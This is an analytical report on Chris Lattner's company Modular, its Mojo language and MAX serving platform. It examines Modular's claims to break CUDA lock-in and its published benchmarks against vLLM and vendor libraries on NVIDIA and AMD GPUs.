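# Chris Lattner and Modular: Hardware Partnerships and Performance Claims on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs

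## Lattner's argument about GPU lock-in and what Modular built

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded the software company Modular in 2022 to run AI models at full speed on chips from competing makers. Its two main products are Mojo, a programming language with Python-like syntax, and MAX, which compiles AI models and serves them to users. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's are the most widely used. Much of the software for them depends on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system and libraries, so a customer who switches to AMD's GPUs has to change software as well as hardware. Hardware lock-in occurs when that change is too expensive to be worth making.

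Since December 2024, Modular has published speed comparisons on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, which it presents as evidence that one codebase can serve both. It also became an AMD partner during that time. In June 2026, Qualcomm, another chip maker, announced that it would buy Modular. In *Qualcomm Acquires AI Startup Modular To Challenge NVIDIA's Dominance*, Sweezy (2026) put the price at $3.9 billion in stock.

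### From LLVM to Google's TPUs

Lattner's argument generalises from his own career. As a graduate student at the University of Illinois, he built LLVM, a set of components for making compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions. A compiler that uses LLVM first turns source code into a common intermediate form, and a separate back end then turns that form into instructions for one kind of processor. Supporting ten languages on ten processors therefore takes twenty pieces of software instead of a hundred. Swift, Rust and Julia all rely on LLVM, and Lattner won the 2012 ACM Software System Award for it, as the podcast Latent Space recounts.

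Lattner joined Apple in 2005, where he built the C++ compiler Clang, helped implement the GPU-programming standard OpenCL, and began the Swift language as a nights-and-weekends project. In 2017 he moved to Google to scale up the software for TPUs, Google's AI chips. There he led the creation of MLIR, a newer compiler framework that he called "basically LLVM 2.0" in Signals and Threads' *Why ML Needs a New Programming Language* (2025), an interview with Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street. He later led engineering at the chip company SiFive.

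Lattner's main conclusion is that AI lacks an equivalent of LLVM. In the CPU era, he wrote in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (2025), a chip maker could write one LLVM back end and gain support for Linux, browsers and compiled applications. AI chip makers have nothing comparable to build on, so each develops a whole software stack alone.

### How a model reaches a GPU

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, as a chain of operations on large arrays of numbers. When the program runs, the framework passes each operation to code written for the chip. On an NVIDIA GPU, matrix multiplication (matmul), which takes up most of a language model's computation, is typically handled by cuBLAS, NVIDIA's tuned library. Other operations go to other libraries or to kernels that developers wrote themselves. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation across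 thousands of GPU threads at once. The chip maker's driver then loads the kernel and starts it. To serve a language model to many users, developers add a serving program, usually the open-source vLLM, which batches requests and manages the memory each conversation needs.

The model's dependence on NVIDIA is in the libraries and kernels, and its Python code need not mention NVIDIA. AMD's stack, ROCm, has counterparts for most of these pieces, including HIP, a programming interface much like CUDA, and hipBLASLt, a matmul library. A PyTorch model can therefore often run on an AMD GPU. Its speed depends on whether someone has tuned the kernels for that GPU, and developers mostly tune new kernels for NVIDIA first.

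Tuning can make GPU code faster by reducing how often it reads and writes memory. Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6*, gives the example of a matmul followed by ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the two steps run as separate kernels, the first writes its whole result to memory and the second reads it back. A single fused kernel applies the ReLU before storing anything, which he says can sometimes double the speed. But there are too many combinations of operations, numeric formats and chips to write every kernel by hand, with hundreds of operations and a growing number of formats.

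### Why Lattner thinks the alternatives failed

Lattner set out his case in "Democratizing AI Compute", a series of eleven signed essays that ran from January to June 2025. It opened with *DeepSeek's Impact on AI*, about how a Chinese laboratory had reduced the need for expensive GPUs by using its hardware better. Most of the other essays recount attempts to get around CUDA.

In Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5*, Lattner recalls how Apple handed the OpenCL standard to an industry committee whose members were also rivals. They kept new hardware features secret until their chips had shipped, so the standard lagged behind. Apple had contributed a specification without a full working implementation, so each vendor built its own version and the versions drifted apart. OpenCL also never gained standard access to Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA's GPUs that do matrix multiplication.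 Lattner says that OpenCL is often five to ten times slower than CUDA as a result. He cites no benchmark for the figure, but code that cannot use the fastest part of a chip will be slow.

AI compilers such as TVM, from the University of Washington, and XLA, from Google, instead tried to solve the problem by generating kernels automatically. According to Lattner, both assumed a fixed list of operations, which suited the models of 2017 but stopped working when language models brought algorithms designed around particular hardware, such as FlashAttention. TVM was late to support Tensor Cores, and vendors split it into incompatible versions. XLA worked very well on TPUs, but Google had little reason to improve it for other companies' chips, and on NVIDIA GPUs it typically relied on NVIDIA's own libraries for speed.

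Lattner also criticizes his own work on MLIR. In *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* (2025), he describes starting it when every framework was inventing its own set of operations. Nearly everyone in the field now uses it, including NVIDIA, but the stacks built on it are still incompatible. He blames governance and incentives more than the technology.

Lattner argues that chip makers treat the chip as the product and software as overhead. They tune a few benchmark workloads for a launch, then move their engineers to whatever the largest customer needs. Meanwhile, the rest of the industry optimises for NVIDIA without being asked. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a similar loop in March 2026 when he called CUDA the company's "flywheel", as Heath (2026) reported in *Trying to break Nvidia's lock-in*. Chip makers also have no reason to fund good software for a competitor's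 product. Lattner told Signals and Threads that AMD is not going to pay for work on NVIDIA GPUs. On this view, portable software has to come from someone who does not sell chips.

The incentive argument is the strongest part of the series. The history is less conclusive, because Lattner tells it as a participant with a product to sell, and a project could have everything the failed ones lacked and still fail. His favourite precedent, LLVM, is also weaker than he makes it. Sceptics once told him that it could not displace GCC, a compiler with twenty years of work behind it. But NVIDIA, unlike GCC's developers, controls both the hardware and the software that a rival has to match.

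Other routes keep existing CUDA code instead of replacing it. Velesko (2026) compares several in a conference keynote on one of them, chipStar. ZLUDA runs unmodified CUDA programs on other chips, but NVIDIA's licence prohibits such translation layers, and AMD withdrew from the project in 2024. SCALE reimplements CUDA natively for each vendor, which gives it the highest performance ceiling but means it has to keep up with every change NVIDIA makes. chipStar converts CUDA or HIP source to a vendor-neutral form and runs it through OpenCL, though a gap remains between it and the vendors' own maths libraries. Lattner dismisses translation because modern CUDA kernels are fitted too closely to the memory layout and special units of NVIDIA's chips to perform well on others. He is probably right about the most heavily tuned kernels, but for the large body of ordinary CUDA code, translation avoids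 the rewrite that Mojo requires.

### Modular's bet

Lattner's alternative, in *Modular's bet to break out of the Matrix*, was to rebuild the foundations instead of improving existing pieces one at a time. Modular's later *ModCon 2026* (2026), signed "Modular Team" rather than Lattner, uses broader wording, describing a bet that AI would not run on one kind of silicon forever.

Modular worked for three years before Lattner wanted many people to use its software. In *The Shape of Compute*, a June 2025 Latent Space interview, he said the company spent the first year making one matrix multiplication run faster on Intel processors than Intel's own library could. Engineers wrote the compiler's internal representation by hand, which he called "horrible". In the second year, Modular created Mojo so that people could write kernels in a readable language, and in the third it added support for GPUs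 and language-model serving.

Mojo differs from TVM and XLA in leaving the kernel to the programmer. It exposes the special instructions of each chip and offers ways to keep the chip-specific choices apart from the rest of the code. The simplest way is a parameter. A GPU has a large, slow main memory and small, fast memories next to its arithmetic units, so a good matmul kernel cuts the result into square tiles. Each group of threads computes one tile from strips of the two input matrices that it has copied into fast memory. In simplified notation:

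```
def matmul[TILE: Int](a, b, c):
    # each group of threads computes one TILE x TILE square of c

matmul[128](a, b, c)    # a chip with less fast memory
matmul[256](a, b, c)    # a chip with more
```

The compiler fixes the value in square brackets before the program runs and produces a separate kernel for each value, so the choice adds no work at run time. The best value depends on the chip. To multiply two N × N matrices, a kernel with tiles of side T reads about 2N³/T numbers from main memory. With N at 4,096, that is about 1.07 billion numbers for a tile of 128 and half as many for a tile of 256. But the larger tile needs more fast memory. If the strips are 64 numbers deep in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, they take up 32 KB for the smaller tile and 64 KB for the larger. Both figures double if the kernel loads the next strips while it works on the current ones. A chip with 64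 KB of fast memory per group of threads then has just enough for the smaller tile.

Tile size is easy to adjust, but NVIDIA and AMD GPUs also differ in their matrix instructions and in how they move data, which no single number can capture. Mojo puts such details in libraries. On the language's website, Modular's *Mojo* page shows a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread looks up its own index and adds one pair, without any reference to a chip maker in the code. The same page notes that programmers can use PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, where unusual hardware demands it, though code that does so is no longer portable. The compiler uses MLIR to carry a program through several intermediate forms, and only the later steps have to produce instructions for a particular chip. Lattner conceded to Latent Space that NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's chips are "actually quite different",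 but insisted that much of the code is reusable. The case for Mojo depends on how much of it is, which has to be tested empirically.

MAX sits on top of these kernels and does the same work as PyTorch and vLLM. It compiles the model's chain of operations, batches requests and manages memory, and it avoids running Python for each operation. Its package is about one gigabyte, which helps servers start quickly. Lattner said in the same interview that MAX was "not as good as something like VLLM", because it lacked some features and supported only NVIDIA and AMD hardware.

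### Throughput, latency, prefill and decode

Comparisons between MAX and vLLM mostly report throughput, the number of output tokens (word fragments) a server produces per second across all its users. Latency is one user's wait, either before the first token or between tokens. Larger batches raise throughput but make each user wait longer, so a throughput figure is of little use without the batch size and latency.

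Serving also has two phases that use a GPU differently. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and the large matmuls keep the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. A model with 8 billion weights in BF16 occupies 16 GB. A GPU that reads 4 TB per second needs 4 milliseconds to read them, so one user can get at most 250 tokens per second, however good the kernels are. Batching helps so much because all the users in a batch, say 64, share the same read. Since decode depends so heavily on memory speed, a chip with faster memory can win a decode-heavy test on hardware alone.

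Single-kernel tests measure arithmetic operations per second, usually in trillions (TFLOPS). An N × N matmul takes about 2N³ operations, so its score is that number divided by the running time. A faster matmul speeds up serving only to the extent that matmul limited serving speed.

### Four conditions for success

In *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?* (2025), Lattner graded his own platform against eleven requirements he had drawn from the earlier failures. He passed it on all eleven, with the reservation that it was still unproven on chips other than CPUs and GPUs. Several requirements, such as "strong leadership and vision", are hard for an outsider to check. Four conditions matter for the narrower claim about lock-in.

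One code base has to run on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, with most of the kernel source shared. If Modular put separate NVIDIA and AMD kernels under one product name, the code would still be fragmented, and Modular would have to maintain both versions itself.

The code also has to come close to the best speed anyone achieves on each chip. Lattner insists on this for NVIDIA's GPUs, since a system that is slower on the market leader's hardware will always be second-class. Beating vLLM on an AMD GPU is weaker evidence of such speed if nobody had tuned vLLM well for that GPU.

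Porting to a new chip has to take little work, because AMD and NVIDIA release new ones every year or two. If each chip requires a large rewrite, Modular will have to keep redoing its software, as the vendors' own teams do.

Finally, customers must not trade dependence on NVIDIA for dependence on Modular. When Lattner wrote the series, the company had opened its kernels and serving code but not the core of the compiler. It released Mojo under an open-source licence in August 2026, and that October it announced access to the source of MAX's remaining core parts in *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*. Ownership is the harder problem. In his essay on OpenCL, Lattner was especially sceptical of Intel's oneAPI because it was open in name but controlled by a single chip maker that competed with all the others. The same objection has applied to Modular since its sale to Qualcomm.

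## December 2024 to June 2025: NVIDIA GPUs without CUDA and the AMD partnership

Modular published its first GPU results on NVIDIA's chips, where vLLM was already well tuned, and added AMD's chips six months later. It made five main comparisons with vLLM in that time. The two named workloads were ShareGPT, which consists of recorded chat conversations, and Sonnet, which consists of prompts assembled from lines of Shakespeare.

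| Date | MAX ran on | vLLM ran on | Model | Workload | Result for MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A100 | A100, version 0.6.3.post1 | Llama 3.1 8B | ShareGPT | Within 2% |
| March 2025 | Not specified | Version 0.8, chip not specified | Not specified | Sonnet | 12% faster |
| June 2025 | MI300X | MI300X, version 0.9.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Small 24B and others | Prefill-heavy, BF16 | Up to 53% more throughput |
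| June 2025 | MI300X | MI300X, version 0.9.1 | Not specified | Decode-heavy, BF16 | Up to 32% more throughput |
| June 2025 | MI325X | H200, version not specified | Not specified | ShareGPT | Equal or better |

### Level with vLLM on the A100

MAX 24.6, released on 17 December 2024, was a preview for four NVIDIA GPUs. Modular's *Introducing MAX 24.6* (2024) gave a headline figure of 3,860 output tokens per second on an A100. Two Modular engineers, Hutchinson and Kenney, published the method the same day in *MAX GPU* (2024), including the launch commands. They sent 500 requests at once, with prompts and answers that averaged about 200 tokens each. They ran each test ten times, treated the first five runs as warm-up and took the median of the rest. For vLLM, they used the settings from the project's nightly tests and chose version 0.6.3.post1 because two newer versions had turned out slower.

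MAX matched vLLM even though it used memory less efficiently. While a model writes an answer, it keeps data about every earlier token in GPU memory, in the KV cache. For every request, however short, MAX 24.6 reserved enough cache for the longest one permitted, 2,048 tokens. vLLM uses PagedAttention, which allocates memory in small blocks according to a request's actual length. Llama 3.1 8B needs 128 KB of cache per token, so each MAX reservation took 256 MB. MAX could handle 248 requests at a time, which reserved 62 GB and, together with the model's weights, nearly filled the 80 GB A100. A typical conversation of 400 tokens needs only about 50 MB, so vLLM could run all 500 requests at once.

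The Sonnet requests were shorter and almost uniform in length, so MAX could run 512 of them at once. Raising its limit from 248 to 512 requests increased throughput by 14% on the decode-heavy version, as expected with a larger batch, but throughput fell slightly on the prefill-heavy version. Hutchinson and Kenney traced the loss to the serving layer, which could not keep up with the initial burst of requests and left the GPU idle.

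Their timings also explain the parity on ShareGPT. vLLM spent slightly less time running kernels, but MAX left the GPU idle for slightly less time between them. At this stage, Modular's Mojo kernels were close in speed to the kernels vLLM used but not faster, and MAX's lower overhead made up the difference. Modular also advertised GPU utilisation above 95%, but that figure is the share of time in which any kernel is running, which can be high even when the kernels are slow.

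This is the most convincing of the five comparisons because anyone could rerun it and Modular had picked the fastest vLLM version it could find. But it covers only one small model on a GPU design from 2020, and because all requests were sent at the start, it cannot show how long users would wait under normal load.

### What "without CUDA" means

Modular described MAX 24.6 as free of NVIDIA's computation libraries. For the next major release, MAX 25.2, Modular used the phrase "built from the ground up without CUDA" and added in a footnote that MAX still requires NVIDIA's hardware driver.

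Modular had replaced the CUDA toolkit, which contains a compiler and libraries such as cuBLAS, with the Mojo compiler and its own kernels. It still used NVIDIA's driver, so "without the CUDA toolkit" would have been the accurate phrase.

The driver contributes little to lock-in because it comes with the chip, and a customer who switches to AMD installs AMD's driver instead. Modular had therefore ended its dependence on the part of CUDA that makes switching difficult, although it still depends on NVIDIA to let the driver run kernels from other companies' compilers.

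Leaving out the toolkit also shrank the container, the package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The MAX 24.6 container was 3.7 GB uncompressed, compared with 10.6 GB for vLLM, and customers who didn't need PyTorch could use a 2.83 GB version. Modular said the MAX 25.2 container was 1.3 GB compressed, 80% smaller than "NVIDIA containers", which it did not identify. A smaller container shortens start-up but does not make a running server faster.

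### The 12% lead on Sonnet

In March 2025, MAX 25.2 added support for the H100 and H200, NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs, and for models too large for a single GPU. These chips were a harder test for Mojo than the A100. Modular wrote that its kernels matched or beat NVIDIA's libraries on them, but gave no figures for that comparison. The only performance figure it gave was the 12% lead over vLLM 0.8 on Sonnet "with the same numerics".

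By then MAX had PagedAttention and several improvements to how it scheduled requests. One of them concerned prefix caching, in which a server processes the shared beginning of several prompts once and reuses the result. Modular credited its new scheduler with gains of up to 10% in some benchmarks where many prompt tokens were already cached. Sonnet prompts all begin with the same lines, which made up about 50 of 512 tokens in the December version of the test. Some of the 12% may therefore have come from scheduling rather than faster kernels, which makes no difference to a customer but weakens the result as evidence for Mojo.

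Two small outside tests later in 2025 gave opposite results on NVIDIA GPUs. In one, the cloud marketplace Vast.ai sent five prompts to a Llama 3.1 8B server. *Modular MAX vs vLLM Performance Comparison on Vast.ai* (Team Vast, 2025) reports roughly 90 tokens per second from MAX and 76 from vLLM. The test has little bearing on a busy server because it used so few prompts and sent them one at a time.

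A user on Modular's forum then compared MAX 25.6 with vLLM 0.10.1.1 on an H100, again with Llama 3.1 8B but with ten requests running at once. In the thread, *Inference performance issue*, the user reported 800 tokens per second from MAX and 1,324 from vLLM, both on default settings. Modular confirmed the gap in a reply and said that turning on prefix caching narrowed it but did not close it. The user had measured with an NVIDIA tool that Modular had not tried before, while Modular's internal tests used vLLM's benchmarking tool and datasets such as ShareGPT. Developers can easily tune a program well for the tests they run every day and leave it slower elsewhere, which is a reason to discount small leads like the 12%.

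### What AMD and TensorWave contributed

On 10 June 2025 Modular (2025) announced a partnership with AMD and the general availability of its platform on the MI300 and MI325 series. In December it had expected to support AMD GPUs early in the new year, so the work took a few months longer than planned. But half a year from an NVIDIA-only preview to a supported AMD product is quick for a small company.

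Customers could use the same container on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs without changing their code. This is convenient, especially for companies with existing NVIDIA contracts that want to add AMD capacity. A shared container does not show how much source code the NVIDIA and AMD kernels have in common, because it can hold separate kernels for each chip.

AMD's visible contribution was a public endorsement. Vamsi Boppana, its senior vice president for AI, said that "great hardware alone is not enough" and that AMD was excited to partner with Modular. He did not mention the benchmark figures, and Modular did not say that AMD had checked them. The announcement did not mention any money or engineers from AMD. TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD GPUs, gave developers free access to the hardware, which matters because few developers have an AMD data-centre GPU to try. Modular later advertised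 total cost savings of 70% from its work with TensorWave, but did not explain how it calculated the figure.

AMD's engineers were improving vLLM, MAX's competitor, for the same GPUs during the same weeks, so AMD gained from whichever program a customer picked.

### NVIDIA's endorsement came before the break with CUDA

Modular had announced a similar collaboration with NVIDIA in December 2023. In *Modular to bring NVIDIA Accelerated Computing to the MAX Platform*, Johnson and Prasanna (2023) quoted Dave Salvator, a director at NVIDIA, who welcomed "full-stack NVIDIA accelerated computing support" in MAX. Modular published both this announcement and the AMD one, and each included a quotation from the chip maker.

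In 2023 Modular planned to build CUDA software deeply into MAX, and Johnson and Prasanna wrote that it "leverages the power of CUDA". A year later Modular was promoting the absence of CUDA's libraries as an advantage. Modular still calls NVIDIA a partner, but its page about the partnership reuses Salvator's statement from 2023. NVIDIA endorsed the plan to bring its software to MAX, but there is no sign that it endorsed the version that replaced that software.

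MAX did not need NVIDIA's endorsement to run on its GPUs, because any company can write kernels for them and use the public driver. Modular's list of supported NVIDIA chips is therefore evidence of its own engineering. Of the two chip makers, only AMD publicly backed Modular's portable product.

### How good was vLLM on AMD's GPUs?

The June figures are much larger than those for NVIDIA's chips. Modular later published more details about them. In its release notes of 18 June, Modular (2025) said the 53% and 32% figures were for the MI300X and named three of the models. In its case study on AMD, it identified the baseline as vLLM 0.9.1.

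"Up to 53%" is the result for the best combination of model and workload, and Modular did not give an average. With 53% more throughput, a customer can do the same work with about a third fewer GPUs, but a customer with a different model may save far less.

Modular's lead over vLLM was larger in prefill than in decode, which is consistent with a real advantage in kernels, since better kernels help most with the large matmuls of prefill. Modular also reported that its BF16 matmul outperformed hand-tuned kernels on the MI300X. But the lead would also be larger in prefill if vLLM had been running with poor prefill kernels.

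That possibility is serious because vLLM's speed on AMD GPUs varies widely with its settings. AMD maintains a library of tuned kernels called AITER, which vLLM 0.9.x leaves off unless the user sets an environment variable. On 24 June 2025, two weeks after the partnership announcement, AMD compared vLLM's default settings on MI300X GPUs with a setup that turned on AITER, switched to a different attention kernel and used a mode that reduces work on the CPU. Throughput rose by about 33% to 60% on Llama 4 Scout and by 58% to 67% on the larger Llama 4 Maverick, depending on prompt and answer length. These gains came from configuration alone and were as large as Modular's lead.

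Llama 4, however, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and AITER has special kernels for that design. The models Modular named, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small, are dense models, in which every token uses all the weights.

An independent study suggests that AITER matters much less for dense models. Georgiou (2026), in *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs*, tested four large models with vLLM 0.14.1 on a server with eight MI325X GPUs. He ran the dense Llama 3.1 405B with and without AITER, restarting the server five times for each condition. AITER raised throughput by 10% with a single request, had no measurable effect with 10 to 50 concurrent requests, and raised it by 3% to 5% with 100 or more.

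Georgiou found that vLLM did need AITER to reach competitive speed on DeepSeek V3.2, which combines mixture-of-experts with a compressed form of attention. He could not isolate AITER's benefit because the fallback kernels were so slow that the comparison would also have measured their weakness. Kimi K2.5, a model of the same type, crashed with AITER enabled because part of the code required a newer AMD chip.

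If the dense result carries over, leaving AITER off would explain only a small part of a 53% lead. It may not carry over completely, because Georgiou used a newer vLLM, an 8-bit number format and a model about fifty times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Prompt length also matters, because attention takes up more of the work as prompts grow. In vLLM's *Beyond Porting*, AMD and the company Embedded LLM compared attention kernels in early 2026 using 10,000-token prompts, five times as long as Georgiou's. On the MI300X and MI325X, AMD's recommended kernel delivered 19% to 36% more throughput than vLLM's standard one. An older kernel that did not fully support the model was up to 4.4 times slower than the recommended one.

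It is unknown whether Modular used the better settings in June 2025. It had published launch commands with its A100 figures, but it did not do so with the AMD figures or state whether AITER was on. Modular's public benchmarking tool, described in its *Benchmark MAX on NVIDIA or AMD GPUs*, is adapted from vLLM's script and works on both makers' chips. Anyone can use it to run a new comparison, but it cannot show which settings Modular used in June 2025.

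A comparison with default settings would still have been useful to customers who run vLLM without tuning it. Tuning it for AMD takes expertise, as Georgiou's trouble with Kimi shows, and AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* (2026) still told users in May 2026 to enable AITER and select an attention kernel themselves. But such a comparison cannot show whether MAX comes close to the best speed the chip allows, as Lattner's argument requires.

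The comparison between the MI325X and the H200 has a different weakness, because it changes both the chip and the software. The MI325X has 256 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 6.0 TB per second, and the H200 has 141 GB at 4.8 TB per second. On a task limited only by memory bandwidth, a program 20% less efficient than vLLM would still run as fast on the MI325X as vLLM does on the H200. Separating the two effects would also require running vLLM on the MI325X and MAX on the H200. The result supports the claim that an AMD GPU can replace an H200 for this kind of chat workload, but not the claim that the customer needs MAX to do it.

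Repeating any of these tests on AMD's GPUs also requires care. With AITER on, Georgiou's results varied more from one restart to the next, and at ten simultaneous requests DeepSeek's throughput ranged from 1,485 to 5,193 tokens per second. Newer versions of vLLM can change the results just as much. In an extreme case on the later MI355X, SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* recorded a 7.7-fold increase in vLLM's throughput within 25 days. Modular's 53% and 32% apply to version 0.9.1, and AMD's engineers have been improving vLLM since.

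## Blackwell and MI355X: Modular's claims from August 2025

In March 2025 Modular wrote, without giving figures, that its kernels matched or beat NVIDIA's libraries. From August it published figures for each maker's newest chip, NVIDIA's B200 (a Blackwell chip) and AMD's MI355X. It also put the B200 kernels on GitHub, so anyone with the chip could check them.

### A matmul for the B200, step by step

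Modular's engineers explained the B200 kernel in four posts between 28 August and 19 September 2025. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Taha, Liu and Wang, 2025) set the target at the 1,763 TFLOPS that cuBLAS reached in BF16, on a chip with a theoretical peak of 2,250. The test case was multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and each new version of the kernel used more of the hardware's features.

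| Kernel | Main change | TFLOPS | Share of cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple loop, one thread per output number | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| 2 | Tiles in fast memory, Tensor Cores | 155.0 | 8.8% |
| 3 | Rearranged addresses in fast memory | 295.6 | 16.8% |
| 4 | Output written in whole tiles | 293.6 | 16.7% |
| 5 | Paired processors | 360.2 | 20.4% |
| 6 | Pipelining | 1,429.6 | 81.1% |
| 7 | Two output buffers | 1,493.0 | 84.7% |
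| 8 | Persistent scheduling | 1,772.9 | 100.6% |

The core of the first kernel is four lines of Mojo. Each thread reads a whole row and a whole column from main memory to compute one number, so different threads keep fetching the same data. In part 2, Dakkak, Liu and Wang (2025) copied 64 × 64 tiles into fast memory and ran the arithmetic on the Tensor Cores. This made the kernel 28 times faster, but it still ran at less than a tenth of cuBLAS's speed.

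The next problem was the layout of the fast memory, which consists of 32 banks that each serve one request per cycle. Eight rows of a small block fell into the same banks, so their requests had to queue. Swizzling, which shuffles the addresses to spread the rows across different banks, nearly doubled the speed. Writing the output in whole tiles did not make the kernel faster at this stage, because it still spent most of its time waiting for main memory.

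Blackwell allows two of the B200's 148 processors, called streaming multiprocessors, to carry out one large multiplication together, with each loading only half of one input tile. This saved fast memory, but the Tensor Cores and the unit that copies data still had to wait for each other. Taha, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed most of that waiting in part 3. They set up five buffers in fast memory and assigned loading, multiplying and writing out to separate groups of threads, so the copying unit could fill one buffer while the Tensor Cores processed another. This roughly quadrupled the speed. Splitting the output between two small buffers then brought the kernel to 85% of cuBLAS's performance.

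Part 4, by Taha, Liu and colleagues (2025), dealt with the time lost between tiles. The result is divided into 256 output tiles of 256 × 256, and the chip has 74 pairs of processors, so the work takes four rounds. Normally each round starts from scratch. In a persistent kernel, the threads stay in place and fetch their next tile from Blackwell's hardware scheduler. The kernel can then load and multiply the next tile while it writes out the previous one, which brought its performance to 1,772.9 TFLOPS.

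### A lead of half a percent

Mojo's 1,772.9 TFLOPS is 0.56% higher than cuBLAS's 1,763. One multiplication of this size takes about 137 billion operations, so the Mojo kernel finishes in 77.5 microseconds and cuBLAS in 78.0. Taha, Liu and Wang profiled Llama 8B on two B200s and found that matmuls took 83% of the running time. Even if Mojo kept the same lead on all of them, the total running time would fall by less than half a percent.

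The result did not hold at every size. On 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the eighth kernel reached only 90% of cuBLAS's performance. Taha and colleagues then reordered the tiles so that processors working at the same time would share more data in the chip's cache, but their results table does not include this ninth version.

They did better on the matrix shapes that a real model uses. Serving Gemma 3 27B involves a matmul of 512 × 8,192 × 5,376, which the standard tile width of 256 divides into 128 pieces, leaving 20 of the 148 processors idle. A width of 224 produces exactly 148 pieces, one for each processor. Mojo's tuning tool searches for such values automatically, and Taha and colleagues reported that MAX matched the best existing implementation or beat it by up to 6% when running this model. This result matters more to a customer than the headline figure.

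Other programmers had reached similar speeds without Mojo. ThunderKittens, a Stanford group's library for writing CUDA kernels, already had fast Blackwell kernels in March 2025, although Taha, Liu and Wang wrote that no blueprint existed for optimising Blackwell. In *ThunderKittens Now on Blackwells!*, Spector, Singhal and colleagues described BF16 and 8-bit matmuls that ran at or near cuBLAS speed. Like Modular's, these matmuls used paired processors and a persistent kernel.

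In 2026 a blogger beat cuBLAS by 4.7% using plain CUDA and PTX, on a later Blackwell chip and in a 4-bit format. The post, cudaforfun's *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, credits Modular and another programmer, Paul Chan, with beating cuBLAS earlier. The same kernel's lead varied with the timing method, from 3.9% in sustained runs to 7.8% with the chip's clock locked. Modular's 0.56% lead is small compared with that spread and is best treated as a tie.

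A tie with cuBLAS is still a good result for a young language, because NVIDIA has a strong incentive to tune its own library for its newest chip. Lattner had insisted that a portable system must not be slower on the market leader's hardware, and Mojo met that requirement for this operation. But a fast kernel on one chip is not evidence of portability. This one depends on NVIDIA's matrix instructions, Blackwell's separate memory for their results, and Blackwell's hardware scheduler. An AMD GPU needs a different kernel, though developers can reuse Mojo's tuning tool and its libraries for describing tiles.

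### The MI355X port

In late August 2025, AMD and TensorWave invited Modular to demonstrate MAX on the new MI355X chip at an AMD press event on 16 September. Nobody at Modular had access to one. According to *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the engineers first used the compiler to generate code for the chip and checked the instructions by eye. TensorWave provided the machines on 1 September. The existing version of MAX installed and served a model on the first day, without using any of the new hardware features.

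The engineers then went through what AMD had changed since its earlier chips:

| Change in the chip | Change in Modular's code |
|---|---|
| New instructions for converting 32-bit numbers to BF16 | Mojo's standard library selects them |
| Larger tiles in the matrix units | More tile sizes for the matmul to choose from |
| Fast memory raised from 64 KB to 160 KB | New tile-size settings |
| Loads that transpose data on the way to fast memory | New loading code in the tile library |
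| More main memory | None, since MAX adjusts its batch size automatically |

With 160 KB of fast memory, a BF16 matmul has room for 256×256 tiles even if it loads the next strips early, so the programmer only has to change the tile size to use the new capacity. The transposing loads needed new code, but that code went into a library that other kernels also use.

On 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the unmodified matmul ran at 1,202 TFLOPS, 77% of the 1,561 TFLOPS of AMD's hipBLASLt. After a few hours of work on the kernel's parameters and "a few more tweaks" the same day, it reached 1,611 TFLOPS, 3% faster than hipBLASLt. Modular spent the rest of the two weeks on other matrix shapes, the attention kernel and the demonstration. Two engineers did the port in 20 small code changes, and one was on holiday for part of the time.

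The starting figure of 77% is the most informative number because it measures how well the portable code performed before anyone tuned it for the chip. It suggests that Modular can support new generations of AMD chips with little extra work. The matmul is about 500 lines long, and the engineers kept one version for the MI300, MI325 and MI355. But they had already spent months supporting AMD's earlier chips, so the port does not show how long supporting another maker's chip would take. Sharpe and colleagues also write that 99.9% of Modular's software is independent of the chip. They do not explain how they counted, and the remaining 0.1% would contain the code that largely determines speed.

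Two engineers got a model running well on the MI355X in two weeks, but supporting everything the chip can do took much longer. The 2026 release notes for Modular's *MAX v26.3* list a new attention kernel that made prefill about 13% faster on the MI355X in one configuration. They also list the addition of matmul in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, on AMD GPUs.

Modular's two accounts give different dates for first access, though the port was fast by either date. The announcement of release 25.6, published on 22 September, gives 5 September instead of 1 September. The later account mentions delays from misconfigured hardware in the first week, which may explain the difference.

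By the end of the two weeks, according to Sharpe and colleagues, MAX delivered up to 2.2 times the throughput of AMD's fork of vLLM, a separate version that AMD had optimised for its GPUs. That tuning made the fork a stronger baseline than default vLLM. By February 2026 AMD had abandoned the fork and was contributing to the main project instead. SemiAnalysis welcomed the change in *InferenceX v2*, calling the fork "second class". The main version has also kept changing. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a 3.14-fold gain for one model, MiniMax M3, on the MI355X since the model's release.

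### MAX on AMD against vLLM on NVIDIA

Modular (2025) made a bolder claim with release 25.6, writing that "early benchmarks" showed MAX on the MI355X could outperform vLLM on Blackwell. This comparison changes both the chip and the software, as did the earlier one between the MI325X and the H200.

| | vLLM | MAX | What the row isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B200** | Slower side of Modular's claim | | Software, on NVIDIA |
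| **MI355X** | | Faster side of Modular's claim | Software, on AMD |
| **What the column isolates** | Chip, under vLLM | Chip, under MAX | |

Modular's result is the product of two ratios: MAX's speed relative to vLLM on the MI355X, and the MI355X's speed relative to the B200 when both run vLLM. The release also reported that MAX beat vLLM "by wide margins" when both ran on the MI355X, so the software probably contributed, but nobody can tell how much without the second ratio.

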